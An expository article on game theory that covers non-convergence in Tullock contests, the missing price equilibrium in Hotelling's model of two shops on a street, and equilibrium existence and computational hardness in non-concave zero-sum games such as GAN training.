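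In these contests, players who take turns best-responding may never converge if they value the prize differently. Suppose that player 1 values it at 100 and player 2 at 10, and that anyone whose rival spends nothing spends 0.01. In the only equilibrium, player 1 spends 8.26 and player 2 spends 0.83. But if player 1 starts at 0.01, player 2 replies with 0.31, player 1 with 5.23, player 2 with 2.00 and player 1 with 12.15. That is more than the prize is worth to player 2, who then spends nothing, so player 1 goes back to 0.01 and the cycle repeats. If k is the ratio of the larger value to the smaller, each round of best responses multiplies a small deviation from equilibrium by −(k − 1)²/(4k), which pushes the players away when k is above about 5.8. The players do converge if they start with positive spending and continuously adjust it along the gradients of their own payoffs, because Rosen's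 inequality holds with weights of 1/Vᵢ, where Vᵢ is player i's value for the prize.

Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*, study repeated bidding in the Kelly mechanism with a positive minimum bid, which keeps users away from the boundary where the matrix test fails. They reduce the test to checking the sign of a single function and show that logarithmic valuations pass it for some weights. For such valuations, they prove that bids converge if all users follow their gradients with suitably decreasing steps or if all play best responses. In their simulations, bids converged fastest under best responses, but sometimes failed to converge when users followed different rules.

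Limiting players to a few spending levels can destroy uniqueness. Suppose two players in a lottery for 100 must spend multiples of 10. A player whose rival spends 20 has an expected profit of 30 from spending either 20 or 30, and a player whose rival spends 30 has an expected profit of 20 from either. Every combination of 20 and 30 is therefore an equilibrium, as is every mixture of the two. Strict concavity still limits mixing. Bilò, Mavronicolas and colleagues show in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in Discrete Tullock Contests* that no player mixes over more than two levels, and that these must be neighbours.

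In some four-player contests with two spending levels, the only equilibrium has irrational probabilities. Computing it exactly is therefore not in PPAD, a class of fixed-point problems that have rational solutions and no known fast method. Finding an approximate equilibrium, for some fixed margin of error, is in PPAD.

When spending can vary continuously, there are explicit formulas for the equilibrium if the players are identical, if R = 1 or if there are only two players. *Solving the n-Player Tullock Contest* (2026), also by Ewerhart, proves that in general no formula built from basic arithmetic and roots gives the players' spending, their chances of winning or their payoffs.

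## Two shops on a street: Hotelling's missing price equilibrium

In the contest with R = 3, the first-order point is not an equilibrium because each player would rather withdraw. With two shops on a street, the first-order point can fail because a shop would rather cut its price far enough to take every customer. Harold Hotelling solved the first-order conditions for the shops' prices in 1929 and concluded that the shops would move towards each other. Fifty years later, three economists showed that when the shops are close together, neither his prices nor any other pair of prices is an equilibrium.

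### Hotelling's prices

In earlier models of price competition, the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Hotelling (1929), in *Stability in Competition*, objected that real customers switch gradually, since many live nearer to one shop or prefer it for some other reason. He used distance along a street to represent all these reasons.

Suppose the street has length 1 and customers are spread evenly along it. Transport costs 1 per unit of distance, and each customer buys one unit of the good, whatever it costs, from the shop where price plus transport cost is lower. Shop 1 is a distance a from the left end and shop 2 a distance b from the right end, so they are d = 1 − a − b apart. They charge p₁ and p₂ and have no production costs.

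If the customer who is indifferent between the shops lives somewhere between them, that customer is at (1 + a − b + p₂ − p₁)/2. Everyone to the left buys from shop 1, which earns

p₁(1 + a − b + p₂ − p₁)/2.

This is strictly concave in p₁, with a second derivative of −1. Shop 2's profit is similar, and the two first-order conditions give

p₁ = 1 + (a − b)/3 and p₂ = 1 − (a − b)/3.

Each shop's profit is half the square of its price. If the shops are equally far from their ends of the street, both charge 1 and earn ½. Hotelling's example has a street of length 35 with a = 4 and b = 1, which gives prices of 36 and 34 and profits of 648 and 578.

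He then let the shops move. Shop 1's profit rises with a, so it gains by moving towards its rival. For example, if b stays at 0.2, moving from a = 0.2 to a = 0.25 raises its profit from 0.5 to about 0.517. Hotelling concluded that shops "crowd together as closely as possible". Customers would be better served by shops at the quarter points, where the average distance to the nearer shop is 1/8, compared with 1/4 if both shops are in the middle. He saw the same tendency in political parties, churches and brands of cider, and economists came to call it the principle of minimum differentiation.

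The principle holds if prices are fixed. A shop that moves towards its rival then wins customers between the two and loses none behind it, so both end up in the middle (Fournier, Van der Straeten and Weibull, 2020, *Spatial competition with unit-demand functions*). When the shops also choose prices, the argument works only if a price equilibrium exists at each pair of locations.

### The price that takes the whole street

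The profit formula holds only while the two prices differ by no more than d. If shop 1 charges less than p₂ − d, even a customer standing at shop 2's door does better to walk to shop 1. So does everyone behind shop 2, because they pass its door on the way and face the same extra distance. D'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, therefore wrote shop 1's profit in three pieces:

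- p₁, if p₁ < p₂ − d;
- p₁(1 + a − b + p₂ − p₁)/2, if p₁ is between p₂ − d and p₂ + d;
- 0, if p₁ > p₂ + d.

Hotelling maximised the middle piece, which is a concave hump. At its lower end, shop 1 sells to everyone except the customers behind shop 2. If shop 1 cuts its price any further, it wins those customers too, and its sales jump from 1 − b to 1. At the upper end, shop 1 sells only to the customers behind it, and it loses them all if it raises its price any further.

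If both shops are at distance a from their ends of the street and shop 2 charges the first-order price of 1, shop 1 earns ½ by also charging 1. To take the whole street, shop 1 must charge slightly less than 1 − (1 − 2a) = 2a, which earns it slightly less than 2a. Undercutting is profitable if 2a is more than ½, so the first-order prices are an equilibrium only if a is at most ¼.

| Price of shop 1 when shop 2 charges 1 | Profit if a = 0.2 | Profit if a = 0.4 |
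|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.390 | 0.390 |
| 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| 0.79 | 0.478 | 0.790 |
| 0.90 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1.10 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 1.30 | 0.455 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 0 | 0 |

With a = 0.2, shop 1 must charge less than 0.4 to capture the whole street, so it would earn less than its current profit of 0.5. With a = 0.4, it can capture the street by charging just under 0.8, which raises its profit to almost 0.8.

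In both columns, profit falls and then rises again as the price increases, so it is neither concave nor quasi-concave. *Spatial Competition with Heterogeneous Firms* (Vogel, 2008) calls this the fundamental problem with the model. An equilibrium can still exist, though, as it does at a = 0.2, where both shops charge 1.

No other prices are an equilibrium at a = 0.4 either. If the prices differ by more than d, the more expensive shop sells nothing and would gain by cutting its price. If they differ by exactly d, at least one shop either can win a block of indifferent customers with a tiny price cut or is charging nothing and would gain by raising its price. In any equilibrium the shops must therefore be on the middle piece, where the first-order conditions have only one solution. Rosen's condition holds there with equal weights, because if the prices change by s and t, the inner product is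 −s² + st − t², which is negative unless both are zero. Rosen's argument therefore leaves one candidate, which is not an equilibrium because a shop gains from the large deviation.

For shops at unequal distances from their ends, the comparison is the same. Shop 1 earns ½(1 + (a − b)/3)² at the first-order prices. It can earn almost p₂ − d by undercutting, which comes to 2(a + 2b)/3. D'Aspremont and colleagues prove that if the shops are at different points, an equilibrium in pure strategies exists exactly when

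(1 + (a − b)/3)² ≥ 4(a + 2b)/3 and

(1 + (b − a)/3)² ≥ 4(b + 2a)/3.

The transport rate does not appear, because it multiplies all prices and profits alike. With shop 1 at the end of the street, shop 2 can be up to about 0.30 from its own end. If shop 2 is any farther in, shop 1 would undercut it to reach the customers behind it. If both shops are at the same point, they compete the price down to zero, which is the only pure equilibrium.

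The best-response formulas in Catonini (2019), *A simple solution to the Hotelling problem*, show how the equilibrium disappears. When a = b and a is at most ¼, shop 1's best response rises with its rival's price, along the line (1 + p₂)/2, until p₂ reaches 3 − 4√a. Above that price, shop 1 prefers to undercut. With a = 0.2, the switch comes at p₂ = 1.21, where shop 1's price drops from about 1.11 to 0.61. At a = ¼ the switch comes at exactly 1. If the shops are any closer together, it comes below 1, so the best-response curve skips the point where both prices would be 1. Tarski's theorem doesn't apply because the best response jumps down, as in output competition with a fixed cost.

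At a = 0.4, best responses lead to a price war. Starting from prices of 1, the first shop cuts to just under 0.8, the second to just under 0.6 and the first to just under 0.4. The second shop would earn about 0.2 by undercutting again, but it earns about 0.24 by charging almost 0.6 and keeping only the customers behind it. The first shop can then take back the whole street with a small further cut.

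### What Hotelling meant by stability

Hotelling knew that one shop might start a price war to ruin the other, and that the attacker's own income would suffer. He did not think this affected his result, because stability is "merely the tendency to return after small displacements". He compared the equilibrium to a box standing on end, which is stable even though someone could tip it over.

Hotelling was right that undercutting would lower the attacker's income in his numerical example. The shop that earns 648 would earn less than 140 if it took the whole street. At a = 0.4, however, undercutting raises the attacker's income immediately, even if the rival stays in business and never reacts.

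Prices of 1 are still a local Nash equilibrium at a = 0.4, since any change of less than 0.2 lowers a shop's profit. Hotelling added that the end of the box gets smaller as the shops approach each other. The price cut that captures the street is just over 1 − 2a, which is 0.2 at a = 0.4 but only 0.02 at a = 0.49. A shopkeeper who knows only the demand at prices near the current one might overlook a cut of just over 0.2, but probably wouldn't miss one of just over 0.02.

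In a footnote, Hotelling considered a case in which his formulas break down. The street has length 20, with a = 11 and b = 8, so the shops are 1 apart. The first-order prices would be 21 and 19, at which the first shop would sell nothing. He proposed 19 and 18 instead, which leave the customers behind the first shop indifferent between the two shops. If they buy from the first shop, the second sells 9 units and earns 162, but by cutting its price slightly it could sell all 20 and earn almost 360. These prices are therefore not even a local equilibrium. *Product differences and prices* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1983) attributes the mistake to a wrong evaluation of the shops' best responses. *Hotelling's Main Street Model* (Martin, 2025) suggests that some passages can also be read as assuming that each shop could count on the customers behind it.

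Hotelling also calculated in a footnote that a shop's profit would start to fall if it came too close to its rival. He dismissed this as an accident of his simplified model. In *Equilibrium in Hotelling's Model of Spatial Competition*, Pitchik and Osborne (1987) acknowledge that William Vickrey pointed out the missing equilibrium in 1964, independently of the 1979 article.

### Quadratic transport costs

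To see whether the shops would still move together if a price equilibrium always existed, d'Aspremont and colleagues changed only the cost of carrying a purchase a distance x, from x to x².

Quadratic costs remove the jumps. With linear costs, all the customers behind shop 2 switch together because they face the same extra cost of going to shop 1. With quadratic costs, they switch one after another because the extra cost rises along the street at a constant rate of 2d. Shop 1's sales therefore fall linearly from the whole street to nothing as its price rises. Its profit is continuous and has a single peak, so it is quasi-concave, but it is not concave. The same is true with the price floor in Cournot competition.

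The only price equilibrium, at any pair of different locations, is

p₁ = d(1 + (a − b)/3) and p₂ = d(1 − (a − b)/3).

When a = b, both shops charge 1 − 2a. At a = 0.4, the price is 0.2 and each shop earns 0.1. Neither shop gains by undercutting the other, because it would have to cut its price to zero to take the whole street.

The conclusion about locations is now the reverse of Hotelling's. Shop 1 earns ½d(1 + (a − b)/3)², which always falls as a rises. If each shop starts 0.2 from its own end of the street, each earns 0.3. If shop 1 moves in to 0.3, its profit falls to about 0.267, and if it moves out to 0.1, its profit rises to about 0.327. A shop that moves in still gains customers at given prices, but it loses more from the lower prices that follow. The shops therefore end up at opposite ends of the street, where each earns ½. The average distance to the nearer shop is 1/4, the same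 as when both shops are in the middle.

The shops' move all the way to the ends depends on transport costs being quadratic. According to Catonini, Economides found in 1986 that shops stop somewhat short of the ends if transport costs are less convex. But d'Aspremont and colleagues showed in 1983 that, under much weaker assumptions, shops cannot gain by moving arbitrarily close to each other. Profits are zero when the shops are at the same point. So if best responses have a closed graph, then as the shops move closer together, either price equilibria eventually cease to exist or equilibrium profits shrink to zero.

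The 1979 article also warns that strictly convex transport costs do not guarantee a price equilibrium, even though they remove the jumps in profit. It mentions a counterexample but does not print it. To construct one, suppose that travelling a distance x costs (x + x²)/2 and that each shop is 0.4 from its end of the street. The first-order conditions give a price of 0.6, at which each shop earns 0.3. If one shop lowers its price while the other stays at 0.6, its profit falls to 0.288 at a price of 0.48, then rises to 0.4 at a price of 0.4, where it serves the whole street. No other pair of prices is an equilibrium either. Since profit is continuous here, the equilibrium fails to exist because profit is not quasi-concave in a shop's own price.

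Making the linear part of the cost smaller reduces the range of locations where undercutting is profitable, but doesn't eliminate it. If the cost is wx + (1 − w)x² and the shops are equally far from their ends of the street, undercutting the first-order price is profitable whenever the distance between them is less than w/(1 + w). This threshold is ½ for linear costs, ⅓ for w = ½ and about 0.09 for w = 0.1. Król (2011), in *On the existence and social optimality of equilibria in a Hotelling game*, cites a result by Gabszewicz and Thisse that some locations have no pure price equilibrium for any positive w.

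Król instead restores equilibrium by making the shops uncertain about where their customers will be. In his model, the customers occupy only a short segment of the street, and the shops learn where it is after they choose locations but before they set prices. The shorter the segment, the less often a shop stands among the customers and close enough to its rival for undercutting to matter. With linear costs and a segment no longer than 1/9 of the street, the game has an equilibrium whose locations approach the quarter points as the segment shrinks.

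### What mixed strategies recover

With linear transport costs and shops close together, any price equilibrium must be in mixed strategies. Glicksberg's theorem does not apply, because it requires continuous payoffs. *The Existence of Equilibrium in Discontinuous Economic Games, 1* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1982; journal publication 1986) proves a theorem that allows certain jumps in payoffs.

Maskin, in *The Existence of Equilibrium with Price-Setting Firms*, states a special case for two sellers whose payoffs jump only at equal prices. The shops' profits jump when the prices differ by exactly d, which the general theorem also covers. Besides bounded payoffs and compact, convex strategy sets, it has two main requirements:

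- A player at a jump must be able to do at least as well, in the limit, by changing strategy slightly. A shop can do this by lowering its price a little.
- The sum of the payoffs must be at least as high at a jump as it is nearby. When customers switch to the cheaper shop, total revenue falls by d for each of them. The sum is therefore high enough at the jump if indifferent customers stay with the nearer shop, which is the dearer one.

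With a ceiling on prices to make the strategy sets compact, a mixed price equilibrium exists for every pair of locations.

Pitchik and Osborne used this result to study the full game, in which the shops choose locations simultaneously, see each other's choice, and then set prices. They looked for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which prices are in equilibrium at every pair of locations, including pairs the shops do not choose, and neither shop can gain by choosing a different location.

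In the equilibrium Osborne and Pitchik found, each shop is about 0.27 from its end of the street, just inside the quarter points, where there is no pure price equilibrium. If both shops charged 1, either could earn almost 0.54 instead of 0.5 by undercutting the other. Each shop instead draws its price at random from two short intervals, usually the upper one, like a shop that holds occasional sales. In an earlier version with the same title, Osborne and Pitchik (1985) put the probability that a shop charges the highest price at about 0.73.

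Only part of this is proved. Pitchik and Osborne could not describe all the mixed price equilibria. They proved that, for some pairs of locations, every equilibrium has a particular form, and they reduced the search for such an equilibrium to solving at most three highly nonlinear equations. They solved the equations approximately by computer for many pairs of locations, and combined the results with their proofs to find the shops' best locations.

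According to their abstract, the equilibrium is unique, up to symmetry, among those in which the shops don't randomise over locations. Catonini describes the uniqueness as speculation. Xefteris (2013), in *Hotelling was Right*, adds that the locations at 0.27 are proved to be only an approximate equilibrium, meaning that no shop can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

Xefteris proves that the original game has an exact subgame perfect equilibrium with both shops at the same location. This is possible because Hotelling's customers buy at any price. Without a price ceiling, the pricing game between two shops at the same point has mixed equilibria as well as the one in which they compete their profits away. Suppose each shop's price exceeds p with probability k/p, for every p above some positive number k. A shop that charges p then sells to the whole street with probability k/p and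 earns k on average, whatever price above k it chooses. Since k can be as large as we like, both shops can earn large profits. However, the average price is infinite, so this equilibrium is hard to read as a prediction about real shops.

Later work has added a limit on the price customers will pay. Kawai and Nakagawa (2025), in *Price Equilibria in a Spatial Competition with Captive Buyers*, also give each shop a group of customers at its end of the street who never buy from the other shop. They construct mixed equilibria in which one shop may attract all the remaining customers while the other sells only to its own group, and they compare the profits with those in Pitchik and Osborne's work.

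Two other approaches do not use Nash equilibrium in prices, and both put the shops exactly at the quarter points. Catonini assumes that the shops can reach an agreement, perhaps a tacit one, that each has reason to keep. The quarter points are the only symmetric locations that such an agreement can produce, because a shop that moves closer to the middle risks a price war.

Martin treats pricing as a generalized Nash equilibrium problem, in which each shop maximises its profit subject to the constraint that its rival must not gain by undercutting it. With both shops at a = 0.4, the constraint lowers both prices to 0.4. Each shop earns 0.2 by sharing the street and could earn no more by undercutting. These prices are not a Nash equilibrium of Hotelling's game, because either shop could raise its price to almost 0.6 and earn about 0.24 if the other kept its price at 0.4.

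## Adversarial training: two networks with opposed goals

Some machine learning methods train two neural networks against each other in a zero-sum game, where one network gains what the other loses. Each network may have billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Neither payoff is concave. A shop on Hotelling's street has only a few prices worth comparing, while a network's payoff can rise and fall many times as its weights change. First-order points still exist, but they may be bad for one of the players, and no known method finds them quickly in every game.

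### A generator and a discriminator

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in 2014. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into artificial data, such as pictures of faces. The other, the discriminator, gives each picture a score, which should be high for real pictures and low for artificial ones. A common payoff is the average score of the real pictures minus that of the artificial ones. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise this difference and the generator's weights to lower it. MIT's *6.S890* (2023), a lecture on learning with several agents, describes this as a game in which the generator pays the discriminator. A similar game arises when engineers train a network to resist inputs that an attacker has altered to fool it.

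Each player's strategy is a complete list of weights, and four weights are enough to show why the payoffs are not concave. Suppose every real example is the number 1. The generator has weights a and b and outputs ab. The discriminator has weights c and d and gives an input z the score cdz. All weights lie between −2 and 2, and the discriminator's payoff is

f = cd(1 − ab).

The generator's payoff is −f. If cd = 1, the generator loses nothing at a = b = 1 or at a = b = −1, because it outputs 1 in both cases. Halfway between these strategies, both weights are 0, so the generator outputs 0 and loses 1. Its payoff is therefore not even quasi-concave. The discriminator's payoff isn't either. If the generator outputs 0, the discriminator earns 1 at c = d = 1 or c = d = −1, but nothing at the midpoint.

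If the players chose the products ab and cd directly, each payoff would be linear in the player's own choice, and therefore concave. Concavity fails because the network multiplies its weights together. Larger networks also multiply weights across layers. Many different lists of weights produce the same network, and the average of two of these lists usually produces a worse one.

This small game has Nash equilibria. One is a = b = 1 and c = d = 0, where the payoff stays 0 if either player deviates alone. Setting all four weights to 0 also gives a first-order point, since every slope there is zero, but it is not an equilibrium because the discriminator could earn 4 by choosing c = d = 2.

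### Daskalakis's challenge

The computer scientist Constantinos Daskalakis wrote *Non-Concave Games* (2022) as a challenge for the next hundred years of game theory. In the abstract, he acknowledges that concavity has made many existence proofs possible, but calls it "too restrictive an assumption". Many problems that a single decision maker faces are not concave, and adding other players does not make them concave. In *Computer Science*, an introduction to this and several other essays, Brandt and Tardos describe Daskalakis's essay as a challenge to one of the most basic assumptions of game theory.

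According to the MIT lecture, gradient descent on a single network finds a local minimum of the loss, which is good enough in practice, but when engineers train two networks against each other, the weights often cycle or move chaotically. (In matching pennies, gradient steps can circle even though payoffs are linear.) The goal of training is also unclear, because a Nash equilibrium may not exist. *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) quotes the essay's central question, which is about finding solution concepts that are "meaningful, universal, and tractable".

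Glicksberg's theorem provides a universal concept, the equilibrium in mixed strategies, but such an equilibrium can be very complicated. *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek, 2026) describes a zero-sum game on the unit square, taken from a book by Karlin, in which each player's only equilibrium strategy is the Cantor distribution. This distribution spreads probability over the infinitely many points that remain after one removes the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever.

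Mixed equilibria are also NP-hard to compute in non-concave games. This is true even with one player, since an equilibrium is then a global maximum of an arbitrary smooth function. If the weights are unbounded, a mixed equilibrium may not exist. In MIT's example, two players each name a number and the larger number wins.

Game theorists have relied somewhat less on concavity than the essay suggests. Novshek's and Topkis's existence theorems don't require it, but they do require each player's best response to move in a predictable direction when the others raise their strategies. Nobody has found such an order in the weights of a neural network, where raising one weight may help or hurt depending on all the others.

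### Pursuit on the unit square

Kosohorská and colleagues give a much simpler game that has no pure equilibrium. One player chooses x to minimise (x − y)², and the other chooses y to maximise it, with both x and y between 0 and 1. This is the pursuer and avoider game on a shorter road.

The minimiser reduces (x − y)² fastest by moving x at the rate −2(x − y), and the maximiser raises it fastest by moving y at the same rate. Both rates are zero when, and only when, x = y, so these profiles are the only first-order points. None of them is a local Nash equilibrium, because the maximiser gets 0 at each and would gain from any move, however small.

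Suppose the players start at (0.6, 0.5) and follow their gradients at equal speeds. Both numbers fall at the rate 0.2, so the gap between them stays at 0.1. At (0.1, 0) the maximiser can go no further, and the minimiser closes the gap, so the players approach (0, 0). There the maximiser gets 0 but could get 1 by moving to the other end. Moving down made sense at first, since the lower end was farther from 0.6. Once x fell below ½, the upper end became the better choice, but the maximiser kept moving down because it followed only the local slope.

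In the only mixed equilibrium, the minimiser chooses ½ and the maximiser chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability. Against the maximiser's coin toss, a choice of x costs

½x² + ½(1 − x)² = ¼ + (x − ½)²,

which is lowest at x = ½. Against x = ½, the maximiser can get at most ¼, and both ends achieve it. The value of the game is therefore ¼, whereas gradient adjustment leaves the maximiser with nothing.

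| Concept | Which deviations must not pay? | Must one exist? | In the game (x − y)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order point | None is tested directly; no slope may be positive in an available direction | Yes | Every profile with x = y |
| Local Nash equilibrium | Sufficiently small ones | No | None |
| Pure Nash equilibrium | All | No | None |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | All | Yes | x = ½, and y = 0 or 1 with equal probability |

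The "yes" entries assume compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs. For first-order points, the strategy sets must also be convex and the payoffs must have continuous slopes. Brouwer's theorem then guarantees that these points exist, as it did for the firms that knew only nearby demand. Of the three concepts that refer to a single pure profile, only first-order points must exist.

Many papers do not make this distinction clearly. Cai and colleagues use "local Nash equilibrium" for a first-order point in their comparison of solution concepts, and Brandt and Tardos write that local Nash equilibria always exist in differentiable games. Their statements hold for first-order points, but the game above has no local Nash equilibrium in the ordinary sense.

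A local Nash equilibrium, in turn, need not be a Nash equilibrium, as the contest with R = 3 and Hotelling's shops showed.

### Does GAN training have an equilibrium to find?

In 2020, Farzan Farnia and Asuman Ozdaglar showed, with proofs and experiments, that the game between a generator and a discriminator may have no local Nash equilibrium, and therefore no pure Nash equilibrium. They proposed a weaker concept, the proximal equilibrium, in which the generator takes into account how the discriminator would respond. The 2023 MIT lecture also lists GANs among the games that may lack an equilibrium, but without an example.

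A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the real data are the numbers 0 and 1 in equal proportions, and the generator can produce only a single number g between 0 and 1. The discriminator chooses a point h between 0 and 1 and scores each input by its squared distance from h. The discriminator's payoff is

½h² + ½(1 − h)² − (g − h)² = (2g − 1)h + ½ − g².

The generator's payoff is highest as far from h as possible, so it always chooses 0 or 1. If it chooses 0, the discriminator's payoff falls as h rises, so the discriminator also chooses 0. The generator then moves to 1, the discriminator follows, and the generator returns to 0. The game has no local Nash equilibrium either. For g strictly between 0 and 1, some small change raises the generator's payoff, and when g and h are at the same end, the generator gains by moving away a little. Engineers see similar behaviour when a generator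 produces only one kind of picture and then switches to another.

The generator could instead toss a coin to choose 0 or 1, which would reproduce the data exactly. Together with h = ½, this is a mixed equilibrium. Real generators receive random numbers as input, so a single network can carry out the coin toss. If the generator outputs g₁ after heads and g₂ after tails, then g₁ = 0, g₂ = 1 and h = ½ form a pure Nash equilibrium.

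The same holds for any GAN with this type of payoff. If the generator can reproduce the data exactly and the discriminator can give every input the same score, these two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Neither network gains by changing its strategy, because the discriminator can't distinguish generated data from real data and the generator can't influence a constant score. The existence of an equilibrium is therefore in doubt mainly when the generator can't match the data, which is usually the case for real pictures.

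Even if an equilibrium exists, training may end somewhere else. In the example with two outputs, g₁ = g₂ = h = ½ is also a first-order point. The generator then produces only ½, a number that never occurs in the data, and loses ¼. Switching to 0 and 1 would reduce its loss to zero.

### From easy to hard problems

The computation needed to find an equilibrium depends on the shape of the payoffs. The easiest games in this section are zero-sum games in which the payoff is convex in the minimiser's strategy and concave in the maximiser's, which makes them monotone. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) measures computation by the number of queries, each of which reveals the payoff and its gradient at one point. In a convex-concave game, the number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the number of variables and the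 number of correct digits.

If only one player's payoff is not concave, the number of queries can still be polynomial in the number of variables and in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. The game (x − y)² is an example, since the minimiser's payoff is concave. For a single player, gradient steps find an approximate first-order point in about 1/ε² queries, so reducing the error to a tenth takes up to 100 times as many.

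Concavity alone does not make equilibria easy to compute if the game is not zero-sum. As the article *Concave game* reports, Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis proved in 2022 that computing an equilibrium of a concave game is PPAD-complete. The problem remains hard when payoffs are strongly concave polynomials of fixed degree and every variable has its own interval. In such games every first-order point is a Nash equilibrium, but players may be unable to find one. (Even recognising a concave game can be hard, as Leon and colleagues showed.)

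The difficulty already arises in finite games. Every finite game is concave in mixed strategies, and computing an equilibrium of a general one is PPAD-complete. Strong concavity adds curvature, but in the coordination game curvature made the equilibrium unique only when it outweighed the interaction between the players.

The standard example of a problem in PPAD uses a huge graph made up of separate lines and loops. A short computer program gives the neighbours of any point. Given one end of one line, the task is to find another end, which must exist. If each point is named by 100 binary digits, there are about 10³⁰ points, and following the line could take almost that many steps. A fast method for any PPAD-hard problem would also solve this one quickly.

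In 2021 Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved that finding first-order points of non-concave zero-sum games is PPAD-hard. Their proof used constraints that link the two players' strategies, like the shared limits on the river. Bernasconi and colleagues point out that the 2021 lower bound on queries held even when one player's payoff was concave, a case that is tractable if the constraints are independent, so the linked constraints accounted for much of the difficulty. A generator and a discriminator choose their weights independently, so the theorem did not cover them.

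*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) settled the independent case by proving that the problem is PPAD-hard even when the only constraint is that each variable lies between 0 and 1.

The MIT lecture explains why a second player makes a difference. Suppose a single player's payoff lies between 0 and 1 and each step raises it by at least 0.01. The player must stop after at most 100 steps. In a zero-sum game, one player's step raises the payoff and the other's lowers it. The payoff may alternate between the same two values along a very long path, so it doesn't show how far away the end is. The path may also return to its start.

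### How the February proof works

In games without opposed payoffs, one can use imitation to prove that equilibria are hard to find. Let F be a function whose fixed points are hard to find. The first player chooses x and earns more the closer it is to F(y), while the second chooses y and earns more the closer it is to x. In equilibrium x = y = F(x), so anyone who finds an equilibrium has found a fixed point of F. This proof fails in a zero-sum game because if one player gains by imitating the other, the other gains by moving away.

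Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead encode a logic circuit in the payoff. Each node is 0, 1 or undefined, and is the output of exactly one gate. One type of gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 0, and 0 if either input is 1. The other copies its input to two outputs, and if the input is undefined, at least one output must still be 0 or 1. The gates can form loops, so the values can't always be found by working through the circuit from beginning to end. Finding values that satisfy every gate is PPAD-complete.

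Both players have variables for each node. The node counts as 1 if the two players' variables are far apart and as 0 if they are close together. For each node, the payoff contains a term intended to drive the variables apart. This term is multiplied by the value the gate requires, so it disappears when that value is 0.

A node's variables also affect the gates that use the node as an input, which gives the players an unwanted incentive to change them. To counter this, the proof gives each player many copies of every variable and adds a term M(x − y)² for each copy, with values of M ranging from negative to positive. For some copies, M almost cancels the unwanted incentive, so these copies work as intended. For the rest, the combined term resembles the game (x − y)², in which first-order points require x = y, so the players' variables stay close together. The unwanted incentive grows only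 with the logarithm of the number of copies, while the range of M grows in proportion to that number, so with enough copies, some values of M are always close to the one needed.

The proof needs a term that drives the two players' variables apart, but by Brouwer's theorem, any term of the required form also has first-order points where the variables coincide. Since these points are unavoidable, the proof makes them hard to find by building a second PPAD-hard problem into the term. Every first-order point of the whole game then yields a solution to either the circuit or the second problem. A fast method for finding first-order points would therefore solve a PPAD-hard problem quickly.

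### Queries and two-dimensional games

The February theorem rules out a fast method only if PPAD contains problems that computers cannot solve in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. In May, Bernasconi and colleagues removed this assumption by counting queries instead of computing time. They replaced part of the circuit with a gate whose behaviour an algorithm can learn only by querying it. Any method that finds approximate first-order points of all smooth zero-sum games must sometimes make a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of variables. This holds even if the required accuracy is only polynomially fine and the method has unlimited computation between queries.

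These proofs need many variables. In October, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) showed in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem is already somewhat hard when each player chooses a single number. They proved that any deterministic method needs on the order of 1/√ε queries in the worst case to reach an error of ε. An error 100 times smaller can thus take at least ten times as many queries, whereas a convex-concave problem needs only a few more.

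They also proved that the two-dimensional problem is CLS-hard. CLS contains the problems that belong both to PPAD and to a class of local search problems, in which each step improves some score. CLS-hardness is therefore a weaker result than PPAD-hardness. In practice, such games are still easy to solve to moderate accuracy, because a computer can check a grid of points. If the payoff is reasonably smooth, reducing the error to 0.001 takes about a million points. The grid becomes too large to check only when one wants many correct digits.

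Kalavasis and colleagues also cite two other results from 2026 showing that finding first-order points is PPAD-hard even for quadratic payoffs if the number of variables can grow. Individual quadratic games can still be trivial, such as the game with payoff (x − y)².

### What hardness means for real networks

Bernasconi and Castiglioni present their theorem as a fundamental reason why engineers struggle to train GANs. The theorem is consistent with that experience but does not establish that it explains the difficulty. It shows that no fast method works for every game, assuming PPAD is hard. The proof uses games built for the purpose, and the games that arise from pictures and ordinary networks may or may not be among the difficult ones.

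The construction is also far from anything an engineer would meet, with at least 2⁶⁴ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) copies of each variable and an error below 10⁻⁴². The proof did not require moderate numbers, and a different proof might improve them greatly, but the current numbers can't be used to estimate how much computation it takes to train a particular network.

Finding the global minimum of a non-convex function is intractable in the worst case, yet gradient descent trains large single networks well. Users of a GAN also need good pictures rather than an exact first-order point, and a generator may produce good pictures while its weights are still changing. A method that reached a first-order point quickly could still produce a poor generator, like the one that outputs only ½.

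### Equilibria against limited deviations

Cai and colleagues make the problem easier by limiting how players can deviate from an equilibrium. Each player has a set of modifications, which are rules that turn any strategy into another, such as "move to 1, whatever you were going to play". A probability distribution over strategy profiles is a Φ-equilibrium if no player can raise their expected payoff by always applying one of their own modifications. If the modifications are all the possible constant rules, this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is hard to compute in non-concave games. The problem becomes tractable when each player has only a finite list of modifications.

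In the game (x − y)², the average payoff must be exactly ¼, the value of the mixed equilibrium, if neither player can gain from three modifications: the maximiser moving to 0 or to 1, and the minimiser moving to ½. Whatever the distribution of x, at least one of the maximiser's two moves would give an average of ¼ or more, so the average payoff must already be at least ¼. The minimiser's move would keep the payoff at or below ¼, so the average cannot be higher. The point (0, 0) fails this test because the maximiser would gain by moving to 1.

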